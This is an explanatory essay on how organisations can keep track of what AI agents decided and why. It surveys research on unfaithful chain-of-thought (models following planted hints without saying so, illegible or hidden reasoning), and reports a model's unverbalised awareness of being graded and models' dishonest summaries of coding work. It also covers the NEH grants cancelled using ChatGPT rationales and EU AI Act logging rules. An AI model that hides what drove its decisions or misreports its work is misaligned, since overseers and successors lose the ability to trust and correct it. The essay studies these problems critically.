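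If the agent writes a training manual for its successors, the hospital can test whether the manual works. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used a suitable design. It randomly gave novice tutors different kinds of written guidance, including expert know-how that a language model had put into words, and had each tutor respond to five students' mistakes. The hospital could give some trainee buyers the agent's manual and others an ordinary textbook, and have both groups work through the same past orders.

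### Whether people need the AI's skill at all

One reply is that the hospital doesn't need its agent's skill. People bought its gloves and dressings before the agent arrived, and competent people could do so again, perhaps at slightly higher prices. Likewise, the four grandmasters had become world champions without AlphaZero's concepts. On this view, the hospital should spend its money on keeping a few good buyers, not on extracting the skill from the agent's weights.

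This is mostly right, which is fortunate because skill is hard to extract from weights, but it assumes that the agent leaves things in a state that ordinary skill can manage. In one of the chess puzzles, AlphaZero, playing White, lures an enemy pawn forward one square and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor exchange. The sacrifice leaves White better off because the pawn has moved, and would lose if it hadn't. A strong player who took over White's pieces just after the sacrifice would have no queen and would have to work out why giving it up was a good idea.

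An AI purchasing agent could leave a hospital in a similar position. If it predicts deliveries very accurately, it may keep only two days' supply of gloves, which works as long as whoever places the orders is equally accurate. A competent buyer who took over might want a week's supply to allow for mistakes, and would start five days short. The hospital could avoid this by requiring the agent to always keep a week's supply. That would take up some storage space and tie up some money, but the buyer could then take over without predicting deliveries as well as the agent did.

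## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A written reason is much easier to keep than a skill. The hospital could require its purchasing agent to write a one-sentence reason for every decision, so that a buyer who took over could read why the agent had chosen each supplier. But this only helps if the stated reasons are the real ones, and a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

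Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it is the one that produced the decision, and plausible if it would convince a reader. An agent might say it chose supplier B because B delivers two days faster. If B does deliver faster, the reason is plausible, but it is faithful only if speed is why the agent chose B. The agent may instead have chosen B because a note in its memory showed that it had chosen B last time.

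A buyer who only has to decide whether to keep this order may not care whether the stated reason is the real one, because they can check the delivery times and see that B is a sensible choice. But an agent that chooses B out of habit has presumably also chosen it for orders where B was slower, and a buyer who believes the stated reason won't look for those orders.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. One way around this is to plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it.

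### A hint planted in an exam question

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to an option other than its first answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning trace, the text the model wrote while working towards its answer, acknowledged relying on the hint. A trace that gave three steps of chemistry and never mentioned the professor would count as unfaithful.

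Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily honest. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

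DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly double its earlier rate. The increase doesn't show that the model had become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosting service may have updated the model.

The choice of judge makes a large difference. Young also scored the same traces by searching them for keywords, such as "professor", and sending any without a match to a panel of three models.

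| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
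| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. In a trace, the model might mention the professor, say it will work the problem out independently, and then give a derivation that reaches the professor's answer. Someone who took over the work would probably read that derivation as a second opinion.

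The low rate for earlier answers is the most worrying for people who take over from agents. Exam questions rarely come with a history, but a purchasing agent often reads notes on its own past decisions. If the agent bases this month's choice on last month's without saying so, one poor decision can become an unrecorded policy.

### What the rates leave out

Young's figures imply that in about one in ten runs with a written hint, the hint changed the answer and the trace didn't acknowledge it. This doesn't estimate how often an agent's records are wrong in ordinary work, such as handling a hospital's orders, where nobody plants hints. A supplier's sales pitch could have much the same effect, though.

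Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of its network, so any account of it in sentences has to leave some out. Many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. Giving the models more computation when they answered also made them mention hints much more often.

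This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the hospital's buyer much. If the agent preferred B partly for its speed and partly out of habit, a record that mentions only speed is incomplete rather than false. The buyer would still be wrong about what the agent would do with a slower supplier.

Models' final answers disclose even less than their reasoning traces. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers from the models Young tested. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found mentions in 93% of traces and no answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out nearly everything. Either way, an organisation that saves only the answers loses most mentions of the hint.

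### Newer models

Repeats of the experiment show that models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. They are less likely to mention a hint when it is right. A successor reading the record may therefore be less likely to find a shortcut that worked than one that failed.

The GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the hints they follow, but outsiders can see only a summary of their reasoning, as with the newest Claude and Gemini models. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the reasoning itself may still have mentioned it. A customer who receives the reasoning as an encrypted item can't read it to check.

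Anthropic examined its model's internal states during coding exercises that strongly tempted the model to game the grader. In about 24% of training episodes, those states showed an awareness of being graded that the model almost never put into words, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This awareness led the model to hedge more and make more of a display of openness when presenting its work, but it didn't change the code itself. In real use the figure was about 3%, so the effect may be minor in practice. Still, the finding means that a careful-sounding caveat is weak evidence that the model took care in its decision.

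### Traces that people cannot follow

A trace can also fail because a person can't follow it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who set the task could follow the text, and a trace in another language scores 0. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. To check the scoring, the researchers inserted nonsense words into good traces or removed important steps, and the scores fell as they should.

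Five models from 2025 averaged 97% to 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. These results are reassuring, but the researchers scored the models only on hard questions they had answered correctly, and a successor may most need the trace of a case that went wrong. The scores also don't account for length.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a test that is closer to a handoff, counting a trace as legible if a weaker model can use it. The paper applies this test to 99,528 traces from 12 models. The test does not rely on a grader's impression, but a weaker model may be able to use text that a person would give up on.

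Some traces are much worse than these averages suggest. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, an April 2026 post, notes that researchers have seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models. It adds that such reasoning is hard to reproduce in open models and that models are unreliable at judging legibility.

In a 2025 experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded about a fifth of the traces as highly illegible. Some were complete gibberish. The experiment ran R1 through an outside hosting company, and when someone repeated it through a different one, none of the traces was that illegible. R1's error rate on the questions with the worst traces also fell, from 78% with the first company to 48% with the second.

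The gibberish was therefore probably a symptom of a faulty installation, and R1 did better without it. The unreadable text may still have been useful, since a model might do better with it than with no reasoning at all. In a test of this possibility, another model, QwQ, was given finished traces and asked only for the answers. The more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length. The hospital should treat a sudden run of unreadable traces as a fault in the service and check the decisions made during that run.

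### Reasoning that leaves no text

An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth runs its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token, and the extra passes leave no text. On many reasoning tasks, k layers run L times can nearly match an ordinary model with k × L layers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report.

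Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computation in the company's most advanced models was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to both Slashdot and 凤凰网. If so, the technique alone hides fairly little, because a long piece of reasoning still takes thousands of tokens, and the model has to write each one before it computes the next.

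GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the difficulty to the models' greater intelligence, not their architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the link between looping and hidden reasoning as an open question.

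Korbak's explanation would be less welcome to a successor. Emmons and colleagues argue that a model has to reason in text when a task is hard enough, but that on an easy one the text may be a rationalisation the model didn't need. Choosing between two glove suppliers is already easy. As models improve, more of an organisation's work becomes easy, and the traces may show less about how the model did it.

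### Asking the AI for a briefing

Before the hospital switches off its agent, the buyer could ask the agent to write a briefing on the open orders, or give the logs to a second AI and ask it to write one.

This works well for claims that the buyer can check against files and events. If the briefing states that the agent ordered 40 boxes of gloves on 3 March and that the supplier has confirmed half of them, the buyer can look at the order and the supplier's email.

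An answer can also leave out facts about the AI itself, such as which model wrote it. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A briefing based only on the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

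Models' reports seem to be getting more accurate. In one of Anthropic's tests, dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the newer versions clearer than their predecessors. Clear writing makes a good briefing quicker to use, though it also makes false briefings more convincing.

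Motives are much harder to check. The buyer can confirm that B delivers faster, but not that the agent chose it for that reason. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment gave only a rough account of what drove their choices, even when they had no apparent reason to mislead. An agent pressed about its motives may also falsely admit to favouring B, just as it may falsely deny it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) tested 11 models and found that when told to report any hints, they had a false positive rate of 68.2%.

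Questions are still worth asking while the agent is running. OpenAI found that a model's behaviour was easier to predict when researchers asked it follow-up questions and read the reasoning it wrote while answering. The buyer should therefore ask for this reasoning as well as the answer, if the provider allows it. A second AI asked to explain the agent's decisions has only the agent's records to work from, and may present a sentence recorded near a decision as the reason for it.

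A briefing is also a poor guide to the options the agent rejected. If the agent asked supplier C for a quote, there will be a message, but if it dismissed C without contacting anyone, its own account may be the only evidence.

If a purchasing agent says "I followed the purchasing policy throughout", checking that short claim means comparing all 212 of its orders with the policy. A second AI could do that quickly and list each order that broke a written rule. It would have more trouble with cases the policy didn't cover, where the agent had settled on its own practice, because it wouldn't know which rule to test.

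### People rationalise too

Human officials also invent reasons for what they have done, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI to this standard. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Position had less effect on the models Young tested. One of the hints moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it changed only about 3% of answers.

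The comparison is also a good reason to distrust a retiring buyer's account of their motives. But a hospital with six buyers has six sets of habits, and eventually someone notices that two buyers treat the same supplier differently. A single agent can apply the same undisclosed preference to every order, leaving no such disagreement to notice. Its stated reasons will probably look equally tidy on every order, whereas a busy person sometimes leaves the reason box blank, which at least warns the reader.

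An agent that has cleared its context window since making a decision can explain it only from the file, whereas a person would also have some memory of making it, however unreliable. When an official adopts a reason that a model wrote, as happened with ChatGPT's rationales for cancelling humanities grants in the United States, that reason may match neither the model's computation nor the official's motive.

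The AI is easier to investigate than a human buyer in one respect, because the hospital may be able to run it again on the same quotes, without its credentials, and leave out the note about last month's choice. If the agent chose B in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 6 of 20 without it, habit influenced its choice, whatever reason it recorded. The test covers only influences that somebody thinks to try. It also requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and the exact material the agent saw when it decided, so the hospital should save that material alongside the stated reason.

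## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT, and the duty to give reasons

A private hospital can largely choose how carefully it records its purchasing agent's reasons, but a US government agency has less choice, because a court can overturn a decision that the agency didn't explain properly. Judges developed this duty to give reasons long before anyone used AI, much of it in three Supreme Court cases.

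### Three cases about reasons

In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission thought earlier court rulings on fair dealing required this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Commission might have had a good reason of its own, based on its experience of such reorganisations, but it hadn't given one, and the Court would not supply one. Courts therefore judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave.

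Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971) was about a six-lane motorway through a public park in Memphis. By law, federal money could pay for the road only if no "feasible and prudent" route avoided the park. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, approved the road without explaining what was wrong with the other routes. The government filed sworn statements of the reasons only after opponents sued. The Court required judges to review the decision using the record that existed when Volpe made it, because people can nearly always think of good reasons afterwards. If that record didn't explain the decision, the trial judge could make officials testify.

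In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), regulators had scrapped a rule that cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because they expected manufacturers to fit the belts and drivers to detach them. The Court pointed out that this was no argument against airbags, and that the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant facts and show a rational connection between those facts and its choice.

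These rules mainly help the people a decision affects, who can see whether it is worth challenging, and judges, who get something definite to check. Officials may also decide more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. The rules also help later officials, such as a caseworker who inherits a benefit claim and has to know why it is on hold. A record made at the time may matter even more to a successor than to a judge, since a judge can order the predecessor to testify.

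The duty to give reasons can change the decision itself. When Volpe looked again at the routes around Overton Park, he could not rule them out, and the motorway was never built through the park. The Chenery case supports the more cynical view that the duty changes only the paperwork, since the Commission reconsidered, reached the same result with better reasons, and won in 1947.

### A yes or no in under 120 characters

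The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work such as books, archives and museum exhibits. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in all, received notice that their funding had ended. Several scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and a group of grantees sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

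The review began after President Trump issued orders in January 2025 against spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. Both were in their twenties and came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office Trump had created. Neither had previously worked in government or judged humanities projects.

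For each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, in under 120 characters, or about twenty words. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel.

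ChatGPT's answer was yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, and the stated reason was that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". The answer was also yes for restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York, on the grounds that this would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the answer was a summary of the description with "#DEI" added.

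NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that he had not known these explanations came from ChatGPT and did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him entries from the spreadsheet, he disagreed with several. ChatGPT had flagged a project to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also disagreed that a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI.

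He had also objected before the cancellations. In an email to Fox on 1 April, he argued that DOGE should spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

### What it took to find out why

The grantees knew none of this. Fox sent them a form letter from an address outside the agency. It bore McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed. Anyone trying to understand a cancellation would have found a different account in each kind of record.

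| Record | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Letter to the grantee | The grant no longer fitted the agency's priorities, materially failed to comply with its terms, and had to end to further the President's agenda |
| "DEI Rationale" column | One sentence linking the project to DEI |
| Emails | The acting chairman objected to some cancellations and regarded the decision as DOGE's |
| Depositions (sworn interviews with lawyers) | Fox used ChatGPT without defining DEI, and DOGE treated every open grant from the Biden years as suspect |

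The letter accused its recipients of breaking the terms of their grants, but DOGE had not examined whether any of them had done so.

When the grantees sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. They contained no account of who had selected the grants or how, and no mention of keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 the judge ruled that this could not be the whole record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, who later succeeded McDonald as acting chairman. When the plaintiffs asked for judgment in March 2026, they used this material to describe DOGE's role in detail, as the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains.

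The emails and depositions changed the outcome of one claim. In 2025, before they were available, the judge had found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority, but with this evidence they proved it. The record still had gaps because some officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. The judge declined to penalise the government for the lost messages, since the plaintiffs had won without them and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

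All this took just over a year. An official who took over the grants in the summer of 2025 would have had the letters and spreadsheets but little chance of learning more by asking around. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one grantee that NEH staff, including himself, "didn't realize it was happening."

### Why a full column was so little use

A successor who read the whole rationale column would have great difficulty deciding what to do with the next grant, although the column appears to contain much of what they might want. It gives a reason in plain English for each decision, beside the grant concerned. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants that it had marked as DEI, and a person could read the rationales for all of them in about two hours.

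ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the discussions recognised the veterans' contributions. It passed a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans". Neither answer gives a rule that explains the different results, but together they suggest that ethnicity made the difference, and the judge used the pair as evidence of discrimination. The comparison was possible only because Fox's spreadsheet included the descriptions and answers for projects that ChatGPT had passed, as well as those it had flagged.

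Fox eventually gave a rule of sorts in a deposition. When lawyers asked him why a film about the Colfax massacre counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race." A successor would have learned more from one such sentence at the top of the spreadsheet than from the column, and it would probably have alarmed the agency's lawyers in time to stop the cancellations.

The order within each of ChatGPT's answers is a further reason for doubt. A language model writes one word after another, and Fox told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no. Unless the version he used reasoned before answering, its yes or no was fixed before it wrote any explanation. The judge suggested that ChatGPT may have detected that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by asking ChatGPT why each project did not relate to DEI.

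The rationales may not have made much difference to which grants survived. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and kept only about 40. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants had a DEI mark, about 420 did not, and DOGE cancelled those because they dated from the Biden administration. A grant without a DEI mark therefore had less than a one in ten chance of surviving. Even if ChatGPT's answer for the Roman laws project had been no, DOGE would probably have cancelled it. McDonald testified that he did not know why DOGE had kept one of the surviving grants, for a project to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia.

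Finally, the column contained nothing about commitments in progress. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, its amount and whether any money remained unpaid. But Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow, had turned down other major work for a fellowship that depended on NEH money.

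The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations, so the agency now has to take up more than 1,400 interrupted projects. Kadetsky's grant period ended a week before the ruling. The spreadsheet shows only how much money was left, and to deal sensibly with her case, an official would also need to know whether she took the leave, how far she got with the book, and whether she could take another year off.

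### What the court decided and what it left open

The judge found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE had punished grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. And DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel them, because Congress had given powers over grants to NEH's chairperson, not to DOGE.

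The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and ruled that once officials adopt an AI's classifications, those classifications are their own. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediate step, but neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant.

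The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary in the sense of the State Farm case, although the opinion lists arbitrary action among the plaintiffs' arguments and is scathing about the rationales. The judge did make the finding on race and gender that ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) highlights. Claims of arbitrary action come under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 left it unclear whether an ordinary federal court can hear such claims about cancelled grants. The plaintiffs had already won everything they could on other grounds, so the judge left that question for the Supreme Court to settle.

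The plaintiffs had not pressed the point either. The headings of the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cover the same three grounds as the ruling and do not include arbitrary action. The Authors Guild acknowledged that recent cases seemed to rule the claim out, and reserved it for an appeal. The case therefore has not settled whether twenty words from ChatGPT can satisfy the duty to give reasons, though it is hard to imagine many of these examples passing.

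The judge relied on State Farm and its successors to order the government to hand over the rest of its documents, and that order brought the use of ChatGPT to light.

The ruling may not be final. The federal appeals court for the region is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. Even if the court disagrees with the judge on equal protection, the facts about how DOGE chose the grants will still be on record.

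### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law sometimes gives the person affected by a decision a direct right to an explanation. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on one such right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it refused to give her the details, which it regarded as trade secrets.

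The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

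The word "actually" sets a high standard for a system built on a language model. A credit-rating company can usually calculate what would have happened if a customer had earned €200 more a month. The experiments with planted hints showed that a model's written explanation cannot be relied on to provide this information, but an organisation could approximate the calculation by changing one fact and running the model again.

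The right comes from the EU's data protection law, so it covers only personal data and fully automated decisions. An organisation can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee approve each result, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Fox's wholesale use of ChatGPT's answers looks similar. But many of the NEH's grantees were organisations, which have no personal data to ask about.

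Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will fill part of this gap once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. It covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. An explanation of the AI's role in the NEH's decisions would have immediately disclosed what it otherwise took 3,700 documents to establish. The article would probably not cover the hospital's purchasing agent, because buying gloves doesn't involve assessing people.

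Both rights belong to the person affected and help a successor only indirectly. If a benefits claimant learns that a tenancy agreement would have changed the result, they know what to send in, and a caseworker who finds a copy of the explanation knows what to look for. But most people never ask for an explanation, so if the organisation writes them only on request, most files won't contain one. It would be better to write the explanation when the AI makes the decision.

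### Whether it is worth requiring reasons

The case for extending the duty to decisions made with AI is that the people affected need reasons as much as anyone else, and so do the officials who may have to take over the work. The AI can also write a first draft of the reasons in seconds. The usual objections are that giving reasons is too burdensome, that the reasons turn into boilerplate, and that an AI will make them up.

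The time needed to write proper reasons is a weaker objection to requiring them than DOGE's haste suggests. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked quickly to stop government employees "dragging their feet", and the American Council of Learned Societies calculates that DOGE cancelled nearly all of the agency's grants within 22 days. If a reviewer needed an hour to read each application and write a proper reason, ten reviewers would have finished all 1,477 grants in under four weeks, which is about the time DOGE took. Some applications would surely take longer than the assumed hour, but DOGE did not need to skip the applications altogether.

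A person can't reasonably spend an hour on each decision when a system makes thousands of small ones a day. It makes sense to reserve people's time for decisions that harm somebody or are hard to reverse, and to check a sample of the rest. A hospital, for example, needs a reason for blocking a supplier but not for ordering each box of gloves.

Boilerplate is a more serious problem, and AI can make it harder to recognize. DOGE's letter was traditional boilerplate, with the same paragraphs for every recipient, so anyone who compared two copies could see that it explained neither case. ChatGPT's rationales mention the plastics industry, metalwork or Dutch architecture, so each one seems to fit its own grant. But none of them explains why plastics or metalwork should count as DEI, and a busy official who reads ten of them might mistake the variety for careful thought about each grant.

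One way to catch this is to check whether a reason would apply equally well to a case that was decided the other way. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise old Boston Pops radio concerts because it would be "sharing valuable cultural heritage". The same could be said of the Papers of George Washington, which DOGE kept. A second AI could run this comparison across thousands of decisions without access to the first one's internal state.

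Invented reasons are the hardest problem. Courts try to reject them, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 when it found that officials had contrived their reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But the evidence in that case came from the officials' own emails and drafts, and an AI may leave nothing comparable. Requiring reasons could even make matters worse if it produces a convincing story for every decision and people stop asking questions.

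Still, a reason can be useful even if it isn't what produced the decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in Giving Reasons (1995) that giving a reason commits people to more than the case in front of them. If a benefits office writes that it refused a claim for lack of a payslip, it will find it hard to refuse the next claimant who supplies one, whatever led its AI to refuse the first claim. The Chenery rule similarly stops an agency from switching to a better reason once it is in court. A successor can then work from the stated reason as the office's official position.

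This only works if the organisation treats the reason as binding, and a person who has to defend the reason will want to read it first. Fox pasted in the rationales, but McDonald's name went on the letters. Each entry should therefore name whoever decided and state the rule, the facts and anything the organisation still has to do. For a benefits claim, an entry not much longer than 120 characters could read: "Refused because we have no proof of address since March. A tenancy agreement would change this. Decided by the agent, checked by Ortiz. We promised to call on Thursday."

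A benefits office could test its AI's reasons before anyone has to depend on them. It could hide the outcomes of fifty past decisions and ask a caseworker to work out each outcome from the stated reason. Someone who read only that a project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" would surely guess that the agency had kept its grant.

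## The logging rules of the EU AI Act

A right to an explanation helps only the people who ask for one, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires some AI systems to log events automatically. If a benefits office stops using such a system, the log may be the fullest record it has of what the system was doing, although lawmakers intended it for other uses.

### Which systems count as high-risk

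The logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines in two annexes. Annex I concerns products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in eight fields, including employment, education, policing and essential services. One of these uses is assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system in one of these fields is not automatically high-risk. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only sort incoming letters by subject. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically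 evaluating people's health or finances, which a system that decides benefit claims almost certainly does.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

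### What the system must record

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The full text (European Commission, *Article 12*) gives three purposes for the logs. They must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after sale, and help the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation.

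All three purposes concern whether the system is working properly. For a benefits system, the relevant events might include a sudden rise in refusals or an update to the model. A promise to phone one claimant on Thursday has little bearing on the three purposes. Article 12 also doesn't mention unfinished work or the reasons for decisions.

The Act specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), the log must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A police officer starting a shift could learn from these entries that two colleagues had confirmed a match at 14:05, but not whether anyone had gone to speak to the person.

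Some lawyers evidently expect more from Article 12 than its wording requires. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts checked technical documentation for fictional AI systems against the Act. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary of their comments, the main weakness under Article 12 was that the systems often failed to log their intermediate decision steps. A log of these steps would be very useful to a successor, but the article doesn't mention them, so a provider could reasonably argue that it must log them only if they bear on risk or monitoring.

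### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a benefits system runs on the provider's servers and the logs stay there, the benefits office may have no duty to keep a copy.

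The Act requires organisations to keep a description of the system much longer than the record of what it did. Under Articles 11 and 18, the provider must write technical documentation covering the system's design and general logic, and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is six months. The documentation might include how the system weighs income against rent, but it won't cover any particular claimant.

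Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including by interpreting its output, overriding that output and stopping the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log does not fulfil the duty of oversight, and that the rules govern a system while it is in operation.

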